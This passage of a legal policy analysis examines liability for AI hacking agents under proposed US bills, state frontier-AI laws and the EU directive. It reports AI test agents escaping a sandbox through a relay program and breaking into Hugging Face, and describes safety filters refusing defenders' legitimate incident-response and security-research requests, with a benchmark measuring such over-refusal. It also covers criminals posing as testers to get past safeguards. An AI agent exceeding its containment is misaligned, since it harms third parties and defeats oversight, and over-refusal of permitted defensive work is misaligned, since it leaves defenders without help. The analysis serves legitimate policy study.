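| A customer lies about having permission and attacks thirty companies | The customer is liable, the developer probably not | The customer | Depends on safeguards, even if the developer never knew of this customer |
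| A tester breaks into a client's network with consent | No offence | No offence, if the bill keeps the authorization element | The same |

OpenAI was both operator and developer in the first case. It was running a hacking test, so it can hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, and the argument would be about its precautions. A jury can decide whether it was reasonable to leave one relay program as a gap in the sandbox, and whether somebody should have acted in May. Those questions concern what OpenAI actually did wrong. For this event, the bill is a clear improvement on the CFAA, which focuses on an intention that no one had.

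The hospital's case is more troubling. Its security team asks an agent to find every weakness in the hospital's network, and the agent follows a connection into the billing company's server. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) places vague instructions like these between deliberate hacking and unforeseeable behaviour, and expects courts to ask how predictable the intrusion was. After the summer's publicity, a prosecutor could argue that any operator knew the risk. But the hospital knows far less about the agent than its developer does and has far less power to change it. A workable rule for operators would depend on whether the hospital had ignored warnings or switched off limits, not on whether it had heard about earlier incidents.

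The third case follows the pattern of the 2025 espionage campaign. The bill would change the law most here because it would impose a duty to act, and the lack of such a duty protected Twitter. It would also weaken the incentive not to monitor, because a court could still find that a developer that chose not to monitor should have known about the misuse.

That depends on whether a customer's attack counts as something the developer's agent did, which is unclear from the summary. It is also unclear who "develops" an agent when the customer supplies the tools and organises the work, as the espionage group did. If the developer is whoever turned the model into an attacker, the group was both developer and operator, and the rule on safeguards would apply to the people least likely to install them.

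### What "capable of hacking" leaves out

The phrase excludes very little. Even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced the exploit behind the June export order. A shopping agent built on a general model could probably probe a website for weaknesses if someone asked it to, and its developer ought to know that. Most agents would therefore meet the first half of the developer rule, and liability would depend on the meaning of "reasonable".

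Negligence law works this way without much trouble. Courts ask whether a carmaker took the care that the danger called for, not whether it knew that cars can kill. For a shopping agent, that care might be no more than a list of sites it may visit. But a negligence claim exposes a company to damages, while this rule also carries criminal penalties, and the developer has to guess beforehand what a prosecutor will consider reasonable.

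Congress could narrow the phrase by tying it to performance in tests, such as finishing a simulated network attack without human help. The tests would need regular revision, because models can outgrow a test within months. Congress could instead tie the phrase to what an agent adds to tools that anyone can already download. This would exempt the developer of a free scanner with a language model attached but still cover a model that finds new flaws in web browsers. Neither option appears in the sponsors' summary.

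How the bill would apply to agents designed to hack also needs an answer. A developer who publishes a penetration-testing agent knows what it can do. The reasonable safeguard is presumably a setting that limits the agent to systems the user has permission to test, but users can easily delete that setting from open-source code. If a court held the developer responsible for the deletion, the bill would do to AI tools what the design test in section 1201 would do to Metasploit.

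### Prison for what a company should have known

"Should have known" is a negligence standard. The CFAA already punishes intruders for some damage they cause without recklessness, but those intruders broke in deliberately. Under the bill, a developer might be liable without having done anything deliberate.

Some criminal laws already punish negligence. In Australia, Slabe worked on offences that expose company officers to up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work. US food and drug law goes some way in that direction. In *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of executives for violations they had not personally committed, with a defence for executives who were powerless to prevent them. But Slabe notes that the Court has largely limited criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and that it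 presumes Congress wants proof of fault when the punishment and stigma are severe.

Slabe's own proposal adapts a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. This puts the burden of proving precautions on the party that holds the evidence, and prosecutors would not have to show that a machine had a guilty mind. However, a defendant that had taken reasonable precautions could be convicted because it could not prove it, which is harder to accept for a person facing prison than for a corporation facing a fine.

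The law should reserve prison for people who were at least reckless and use fines on the company to enforce the negligence standard. Murphy's warning to executives would still have force, because an executive who had read the reports from late May and ordered the next test in the same sandbox would be reckless under any definition. An executive whose engineers had never passed on the reports would not be reckless, although the company might well have been negligent.

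Slabe believes that a responsible laboratory would have "little to worry about". That claim is more plausible once there are standards to meet. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record every decision to lower a safeguard, the containment they relied on and who approved it. Such records would help an honest company, and keeping them might prompt someone to ask whether the sandbox is really sealed. But they could also become paperwork that lawyers prepare for a jury, without changing how the test is run.

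### Authorized testing and the Justice Department's promise

The CFAA's authorization element protects anyone who tests with the owner's consent. If the bill makes operators and developers liable for the CFAA's existing offences, as its summary suggests, that protection should still apply. A consultant who uses an agent inside a client's network has permission for whatever the agent does there.

Researchers without a client's permission have weaker protection. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has directed federal prosecutors to decline a CFAA case when the defendant was doing good-faith security research. Its definition of such research closely resembles the one in the copyright exemption. Bailey helped develop the department's approach. The policy has reassured many researchers, but the department can withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing.

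The federal research policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and the bill would let them enforce the hacking statute. A researcher whose agent accidentally accessed the wrong server could comply with the federal policy and still face charges from an attorney general in another state. State officials are already active in this area. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under its consumer-protection laws, after 15 states had jointly demanded records and tighter controls. If Congress wants states to enforce a hacking statute, it should write the research policy into the statute at the same time.

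Careless wording would harm evaluators most. METR, the AI Security Institute and the AI companies can measure what a model can do only if they run it without its usual refusals. If a court took "reasonable safeguards" to mean those refusals, it would penalise the tests that reveal the danger. When customers are using the agent, the term should refer to refusals and account checks. When the agent is under test, it should refer to monitoring and containment, the safeguard that failed at OpenAI in July.

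### Objections from the Senate and from a former prosecutor

Hawley's Republican colleagues mostly worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said that the United States must stay competitive, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. Competition with China is a better argument against a pause in development than against this bill, which would make careless testing more expensive but would not stop anyone from training a model. The day before the hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, responded that Congress could not rely on voluntary promises alone.

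Bailey questioned the choice of statute, telling Johnson that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology, so it is unclear that amending this one to cover agents would help. A special rule for AI agents would also treat similar conduct differently. If a company's conventional scanning program broke into a stranger's server through carelessness, the existing intent requirement would protect the company, but if an AI agent did the same thing, the company's managers might face charges. The sponsors could reply that conventional programs seldom choose new targets on their own.

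Criminal liability could also discourage the kind of disclosure that revealed the problem. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and they might never have known if Anthropic had not investigated and told the public. A "should have known" rule gives a company good reason to investigate, since ignorance would be no defence, but it also gives the company a reason to keep quiet about what it finds. Congress could weaken the incentive to keep quiet by promising lighter treatment to developers that promptly tell their victims, but the sponsors' summary contains no such promise.

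## Strict and product liability bills for frontier AI developers

Several other proposals focus on compensating victims rather than on prison. By the autumn of 2026, developer liability had support in the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that making developers liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety (Uren 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that existing law is enough. He warns that an AI agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent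 blame unclear*).

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wrote two model bills for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) imposes strict liability, and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* applies ordinary product law to AI models. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 is already law, and member states must have national rules in place by 9 December 2026.

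| Measure | Who may sue | Harm covered | What the victim must prove about the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-liability model bill | Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm; the state attorney general | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | No fault or defect |
| Product-liability model bill | Whoever state product law allows | Whatever state product law covers, with no minimum | A defect |
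| CLAIM Act draft | People harmed, including third parties | Harm caused by a developer's agents | No lack of care |
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals and classes of individuals; federal and state attorneys general | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect |
| EU directive | Individuals | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | A defect |

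### A factory's $40 million loss

Suppose a criminal subscribes to a hosted model, poses as a penetration tester, and uses the model to break into a company that makes lorry parts. He locks its production systems and threatens to publish its designs. The factory stands idle for three weeks, and the company loses $30 million in profits, spends $6 million rebuilding its systems and pays a $4 million ransom. Nobody is hurt. The criminal owes the company for all of these losses, but he has disappeared, so the company considers suing the model's developer.

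The company would probably recover nothing under the strict-liability bill, even though that bill sounds the most generous to victims. The company's loss is far below the $1 billion harm threshold, the minimum damage at which the bill applies. Plaintiffs can add up property damage over twelve months, but passing the threshold would take 167 attacks like this one if a court counted only the $6 million spent on rebuilding, or 26 if it counted the whole $40 million. The first victim would have to wait to find out whether enough other attacks followed for the bill to apply.

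The bill sets no minimum dollar amount for disruption of critical infrastructure. It uses a federal definition that covers systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety, and adds assets of similar importance to the state. A single maker of lorry parts is unlikely to qualify, but the only factory making a component for the power grid might. In that case the developer could owe the full $40 million without having done anything wrong, and the attorney general's usual penalty limit of $5 million per violation would not apply.

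The institute justifies strict liability by pointing to harm too large for any victim to absorb or insure against, and a $40 million loss may well be insurable. But the threshold excludes most of the damage from hacking, because ransomware gangs typically cause financial losses spread over many victims rather than one disaster that kills a hundred people.

The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in a training run and that control a model capable of catastrophic harm. It exempts universities and the model's business and individual users, such as a hospital's security team, unless they are affiliated with the developer.

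### What makes a model defective

Under the institute's product-liability bill, the company would not need to reach any threshold, but it would have to show that the model was defective. In deciding whether it was, courts would have to consider whether the model's safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable evasion, whether the developer monitored use, and whether it tested the model's hacking ability before release.

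The company's lawyers would argue that a careful developer would have noticed the extortion. The developer would answer that the criminal lied about having permission and that a real tester makes the same requests. This is close to a negligence dispute, but the bill gives the company two advantages. The developer must keep its test results and usage logs for six years, and a court may hold any missing records against it. The developer also cannot win merely by showing that its safeguards matched the state of the art.

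State product law might still exclude most of the loss, because American courts generally do not allow product-liability claims for purely financial losses. The company might recover its rebuilding costs and the resulting lost profits if a court treated the locked computers as damaged property, but it might recover nothing if the court saw only a loss of business. The bill does not define harm, so it leaves this question to each state.

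The bill is also less favorable to defenders than its companion. It makes anyone who uses a model, even for their own purposes, a "deployer", and deployers can share liability when a defective model causes harm. If a hospital's agent accessed a supplier's server by mistake, the supplier could sue both the hospital and the developer and might collect the full amount from the hospital, which would then have to recover the developer's share itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) nonetheless presents the bill as a measure for the few companies that train or control the largest models.

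### A bill that covers financial loss but may exclude companies

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, fits the factory's loss much better because its definition of harm includes financial injury, which covers the lost profits. The company could allege that the developer was careless in designing the model. It would then have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not expressly define that term.

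The company could also rely on strict liability, which covers a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. Since the 2025 espionage campaign, developers cannot plausibly claim that they could not foresee intruders posing as testers. If the company proved the defect, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". If a deployer's intentional misuse also contributed to the harm, the bill makes each party liable for the portion its own conduct caused. If a jury attributed a quarter of the loss to the developer, the company would recover $10 million from it.

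The company may not be able to sue, however. The bill's definition of a "person" includes corporations, and the heading of its main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section creating the right to sue lists only the attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A state attorney general could bring a case, but the bill provides for damages "on behalf of individuals", so the company may have no way to recover the factory's loss, even though the bill recognises it. Congress could fix this by adding a word or two.

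Hawley and Durbin introduced the bill after several teenagers who had used chatbots died, and hacking tools were not their main concern. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared an AI system to a defective toy car. Their focus on other harms may explain the bill's broad definition of an AI system, which covers any software that can make or facilitate recommendations or actions by "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". That arguably includes a conventional scanner that ranks security flaws and an exploit program written by one person and given away. The bill does not exempt free software or small developers.

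The developer of such a program would have some defences. One is that a program that could not exploit flaws would hardly be a reasonable alternative design for a program meant to test them. But the developer would have to raise that defence in court, against a claim that criminal misuse was foreseeable, which it always is for these tools.

If a court cannot reach the developer, or the developer is insolvent, whoever deployed the system can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. A hospital that runs an agent built on a Chinese company's model could therefore be liable for defects that it did not create and could not detect.

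### The CLAIM Act and the European directive

In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) describes the CLAIM Act as an attempt to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and to make it easier for third parties to sue. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. The lorry-parts company never bought the model, so it is the kind of third-party victim the draft is meant to help.

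Under the CLAIM Act, as under the AI Agent Accountability Act, the result depends on whether an attack that a customer orders counts as harm by the developer's agent. If it does, the developer would in effect insure every victim of its users. If it doesn't, the victim gets nothing, and the CLAIM Act would mainly affect accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

Under the European directive, the company in the factory case could not claim for its $40 million loss, because only natural persons can claim compensation. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss does not trigger liability. If the criminal had also wiped the family photographs from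 an employee's own laptop, the employee could claim for restoring them.

The directive is fairly generous to individuals. It treats software as a product, including AI provided over the internet. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer owes the victim no less when a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

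Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its author develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. When a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for any defect, not the volunteer who wrote the code. This puts liability on the business that profits and can buy insurance. The rule is harder to apply to a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services, since a court could easily regard the release as a commercial activity.

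### Dynamite, tigers and AI models

The strict-liability bill rests on an old category in American law. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if they took every precaution, and so must the owner of a pet tiger that bites a neighbour. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil uses both examples and describes such activities as uncommon and able to create large risks for others even when done carefully. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he applies the economic idea of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The developer and its customer both gain from a sale, but a stranger may bear the cost.

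Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, argues for strict liability specifically for hacking in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro 2026). He argues that models are increasingly good at breaking into computers and that their safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Some risk therefore remains however careful the developer is, which is the mark of an ultrahazardous activity. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a field where the research changes every few months. Porcaro would let victims collect from either the company that hosts the model or the person who uses it.

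Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to risks of physical harm, not to financial loss or stolen data. That is a serious problem for the factory's claim, but less of one for a claim over an attack that shuts down a hospital's ventilators. A court might also hesitate to apply the doctrine because it excludes activities in common use, and people now use AI models for everyday tasks. The institute's bill avoids this difficulty by defining the dangerous activity as developing and releasing frontier models, which few companies do.

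Causation is easier to prove when blasting at a quarry damages a neighbouring house, because the damage is immediate and no criminal is involved. The lorry-parts company would have to show that it probably would not have lost the money without the model. If the criminal could have carried out the same attack with a free exploit program or a weaker model, the developer can argue that the company would have lost the money anyway. Logs might settle the question for a hosted model, but the developer holds them.

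A stronger objection to strict liability is that the attacker is at fault. Under a leading restatement of American tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if a highly significant risk remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and an extortionist does not take such care. Courts have rejected strict liability for gun makers over shootings, partly because the danger came from how criminals used the guns rather than from making or selling them.

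However, a third party's crime does not always protect the defendant from liability. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site outside Anchorage to hide their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court still held that the companies responsible for the site were strictly liable. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), US nuclear operators also remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. The paper concludes that AI companies should likewise be held responsible for misuse of their systems.

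A hosted model is more like the explosives store than a gun, because it stays on the developer's servers and the criminal gets access by lying. The analogy is imperfect because the developer invites the public in and sells access to most of them, whereas the Alaska companies were trying to keep people out. Still, the developer's continuing control is a better reason for holding it liable than the general claim that AI is dangerous.

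Whether developers should pay for misuse is disputed. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" framework for federal policy under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. LawAI, a research institute, took the opposite view in a statement to senators, arguing that existing law will do too little to deter criminal misuse. A developer that never pays for misuse has less reason to spend money preventing it, and increasing the criminal's liability will not help if nobody can find him.

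*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes improving negligence law instead of replacing it. Developers' duty of care would extend to financial injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, and a jury could hear such claims without further evidence that the developer had been careless. An agent that helps run an extortion plot seems to fit this description. The factory might then recover under negligence law, although the developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

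### How strict liability can stop a useful release

Suppose that releasing a model would bring its developer $20 million. Outside defenders, such as hospitals and software maintainers, would gain $100 million, mostly by fixing flaws before criminals found them. Criminals would use the model to cause $60 million of harm. Society would gain $60 million overall (20 + 100 − 60), but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $40 million (20 − 60), so it would not release the model.

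The developer could release the model without loss if it collected another $40 million from the defenders, but that is difficult because many of the people who benefit never buy anything. When Mozilla fixes a flaw that a model has found, everyone who uses Firefox is safer, and none of them pays the model's developer. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly on this ground, arguing that it accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders better than strict liability does.

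One argument for liability is that developers who do not pay for harm release too much. A commentary on California's SB 1047, published by LawAI, applies the standard economic point that activities that impose costs on others tend to be overproduced. If releasing a model earns the developer $20 million, benefits defenders by $5 million, and causes $60 million in harm, society loses $35 million overall. A developer with no liability still earns its $20 million, so it releases the model anyway.

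Suppose the developer could also spend $5 million on a safeguard that cuts the harm from $60 million to $25 million. The table shows what the developer would do under each rule and the result for society, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Developer's choice | Developer's gain | Society's gain if defenders gain 100 | Society's gain if defenders gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Release without the safeguard | 20 | 60 | −35 |
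| Negligence | Release with the safeguard | 15 | 90 | −5 |
| Strict liability | No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Negligence does best when the benefits to outsiders are large, and strict liability when they are small. The negligence row assumes that a court would recognise the missing safeguard as unreasonable, which is optimistic. If no outsider could tell that the safeguard was possible, the developer would leave it out and the result would be the same as under no liability. The row also leaves out the possibility that a court could decide that releasing the model at all was unreasonable, which is pessimistic, though courts find that much harder to judge than a missing precaution.

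The strict-liability row probably overstates how much the rule would discourage releases, because many victims will never find out which model an attacker used. If victims could recover only a quarter of the harm, the developer would owe $15 million without the safeguard and about $6 million with it. It would gain about $9 million by releasing the model with the safeguard and $5 million by releasing it without. Imperfect enforcement would then give a good result when outside benefits were large, though a court could hardly produce that result on purpose.

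For cyber-capable models, the outside benefits look large, given how many flaws defenders have already fixed with them. This is a reason to prefer a negligence rule for ordinary financial losses like the factory's. A government could also pay for some of the outside benefit. With the safeguard installed, the fully liable developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model. A public contract worth slightly more than that, to give hospitals and maintainers access, would make the release worthwhile.

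### Losses larger than the developer

Strict liability can also be too weak. If a developer is worth $2 billion and its model causes $50 billion of damage, the victims recover at most 4% of their losses. The developer has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $50 billion or $5 billion, since either would bankrupt it.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a notice of a talk he gave there, says the required coverage would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer that had to pay for an attack would want to examine a developer's safeguards before setting a price, so it might catch careless developers before a release. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few losses of this kind to study. They also rely on most customers not claiming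 at once, but one new way to bypass a model's safeguards could lead to thousands of attacks in the same week.

Weil proposes punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, for risks too large to insure. A developer would pay them after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, so that it is charged for the larger risk while it can still pay. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and constitutional limits on their size could also be an obstacle. If a judge capped them at nine times the compensation, as Judge Hamilton did for NSO, punitive damages for the factory's $40 million loss could be at most $360 million.

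Kierans and colleagues describe a different compromise for nuclear power, in which the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps an operator's liability for a US reactor accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. This ensures that victims receive some money quickly, but the damage could exceed the cap.

Ramakrishnan argues that no change to liability rules can solve every problem, because the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. He thinks government bodies or neutral experts must check, before harm occurs, how developers investigate and reduce those risks. Weil would put liability at the center of AI governance, but accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that other policies may have to fill the gaps left by a system that applies only after harm occurs.

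## State frontier-AI laws and defenders' access to models

While the liability proposals are pending, California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful AI models. These laws require developers to prepare for disasters, including cyberattacks, but do not make them liable for a customer's attacks. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits under their laws. The lorry-parts company could not use either law to recover its $40 million, though neither prevents it from suing for negligence.

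None of the four laws restricts security researchers, but they may still affect what a hospital's security team can do with a hosted model. A developer that has to plan for cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse requests that look like part of an attack, including many that are defensive.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk" and what it does to reduce that risk. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

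New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act follows California's law closely but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those of California and New York. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

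Connecticut's rules for frontier developers are in a long act on online safety. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review by a group that promotes vulnerability-disclosure policies, mistakenly counts Connecticut among the states that require a published safety framework. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) labels the section as whistleblower protections, and the duties that Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* lists for large developers all concern handling employees' reports.

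| Measure | In force | Cyber risk covered | Harm threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | A cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Same | Same | Same |
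| Illinois | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same | Same | Same, plus audits |
| Connecticut | 1 October 2026 | Same, but limited to unauthorised access that does damage | Same | Protect whistleblowers |
| Michigan bill | Pending | A cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a protocol; yearly audit |

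Under the four enacted laws, a single incident must cause the harm. The threshold is high, but a cyberattack could plausibly reach it. Estimates of the worldwide damage from NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack, run to about $10 billion.

### Three descriptions of a cyberattack

Suppose a hospital hires a penetration tester. On Monday she asks a hosted model to explain a flaw in the hospital's patient portal and write code to exploit it, then runs the code herself. On Tuesday evening she tells an AI agent to attack the portal and goes home.

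The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) covers attacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model, which describes the kind of help given on both days. The bill does not define "cyberattack" or mention permission. A court would probably hold that a test the hospital paid for is not an attack, but a developer's lawyer deciding what the company must guard against would find nothing in the bill to confirm that. A separate clause narrows the bill somewhat by counting harm inflicted by another person only if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely".

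Under the wording in California, New York and Illinois, Monday's work is plainly outside the definition because the tester directs every step. Tuesday's work is less clear-cut because nobody is watching the agent while it works. disclose.io points out that an automated scanner on an authorised job may have no meaningful human oversight, so the wording does not by itself distinguish that scanner from an intruder. None of the three laws defines "cyberattack".

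The oversight wording also excludes many crimes. All three laws count expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon as a catastrophic risk even if a person directs every step, but they have no equivalent for hacking. If a gang used a model to plan and write an attack on a power grid and reviewed each stage, the attack would fall outside the cyber category no matter how many people it killed. The 2025 espionage campaign would be borderline, because people chose the targets and the agent did most of the rest.

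Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack is the best one for testers. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines it as getting into someone's machines or data without permission, or beyond the permission given, and also impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. The hospital agreed to the test, so neither day's work qualifies. If Tuesday's agent strayed into the billing company's server, its access would be unauthorised, but the intrusion would be a cyberattack only if it also impaired data or a system.

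That second condition excludes an intruder who copies a million patient records and changes nothing, because the intruder has not impaired the integrity or availability of anything. The Connecticut act separately covers conduct that would be theft if a person did it, which may or may not include copying data. The U.S. export exception for security tools avoids this gap by including confidentiality.

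Connecticut's wording has little practical effect for now. It determines which dangers employees can report with legal protection, not which requests developers should block. The states that do require safety frameworks have not adopted it.

### From a legal duty to a refused request

The harm thresholds are so high that no ordinary penetration test comes near them. disclose.io nonetheless traces a route from these laws to the tester's refused request:

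1. The law requires the developer to have a safety framework.
2. Because the law lists cyberattacks, the framework has to treat hacking ability as a risk to track.
3. The developer applies safeguards to the risks it tracks.
4. The safeguards are broad, because a request from a tester looks the same as one from an intruder.
5. The developer therefore refuses more legitimate requests than it would have without the law.

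The texts support the first step and most of the third, since developers must describe their safeguards in their frameworks and follow them. The fourth comes from voluntary draft guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2025 and has not finalized. NIST acknowledged that security research may be hard to distinguish from misuse without more context, which makes refusals and request filters difficult to design.

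disclose.io regards only the last step as inference. The second is also weaker than it looks in the states that have passed laws, because what they list is an attack without human oversight. Blocking Monday's request does little about that danger, since a person was in charge throughout. A developer may still block it, on the theory that a model able to write exploits for a tester can also use them on its own. But the chain fits Michigan's "assisted by" wording much better, and Michigan has not passed its bill.

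The laws' definitions of catastrophic risk also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from another source. If the tester asks for exploit code that anyone can download, the developer does not have to treat the answer as part of a catastrophic risk.

Legal pressure on a developer is probably strongest after it publishes its framework. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for a later one. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company that has promised a strict filter must publicly justify relaxing it. But these rules also encourage a cautious company to promise as little as it can.

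The state laws have probably had little effect on refusals of hacking requests yet, though New York's and Illinois's are not yet in force. Developers were already refusing such requests before legislators drafted any of these laws. disclose.io accepts this, but argues that the laws give the filters "a legal rationale and a board-level audience" and give developers a reason never to loosen them. However, OpenAI relaxed its filters for vetted users in April 2026, more than three months after California's law took effect. The clearest case of a government causing a stricter filter is the federal export order of June, after which Anthropic trained the classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often.

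### Europe's duties and the bill to override the states

The European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Many of them follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories to the code must assess the risk of cyber offence, which includes making attacks easier for human criminals. In that respect the code resembles Michigan's bill more than California's law, and it sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026.

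The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. If it passed, it could override the state definitions, good and bad, and it contains no protection for security research to replace them. disclose.io reported in late August that the bill was before two House committees and that neither had scheduled a hearing. Like the other pending federal bills, it lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first.

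### The responders whose requests were blocked

Broad filters had already hindered defenders. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff had a long log of the agents' actions to analyze. They wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, find which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models over the internet. Their requests included large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards of the providers, which Hugging Face did not name, blocked them. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept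 the intruder's data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident. That is good advice for a company with its own AI engineers and spare computing power, but a small hospital has neither.

In this incident, a filter failed on a fairly easy case. The responders wanted an explanation of an attack that had already happened, not a new attack, and the filter reacted to the attack code in the log. The incident does not show how much harm the refusals did, because the responders quickly found a substitute.

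### Testing refusals on real flaws

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues have measured how often this kind of mistake occurs. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, built a test from 430 software flaws, most of them real and a few from hacking contests. For each flaw they made three separate requests:

- analysis, which means finding and explaining the flaw in the code;
- a proof of concept, which shows that someone can trigger the flaw;
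- an exploit, which uses the flaw to run commands or steal information.

One of the flaws is in PHP, the web programming language. The analysis describes a function that mishandles errors, the proof of concept crashes PHP, and the exploit gives an attacker remote control of the server.

Proofs of concept are hard to classify because some only crash a program while others are nearly finished exploits. Three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4 by how much work an attacker would still have to do. Saebo and colleagues checked the scores by giving working proofs of concept to two open-weight models and asking for exploits. With a proof of concept that scored 4, a DeepSeek model succeeded on 26 of 27 flaws, compared with 15 without it. However, any two of the experts agreed on whether a request was safe or risky only about 82% of the time.

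The researchers counted all the analysis requests and the proofs of concept scoring 1 or 2 as safe, 587 requests in total. They counted the other 703, including every exploit, as risky, and then tested ten models.

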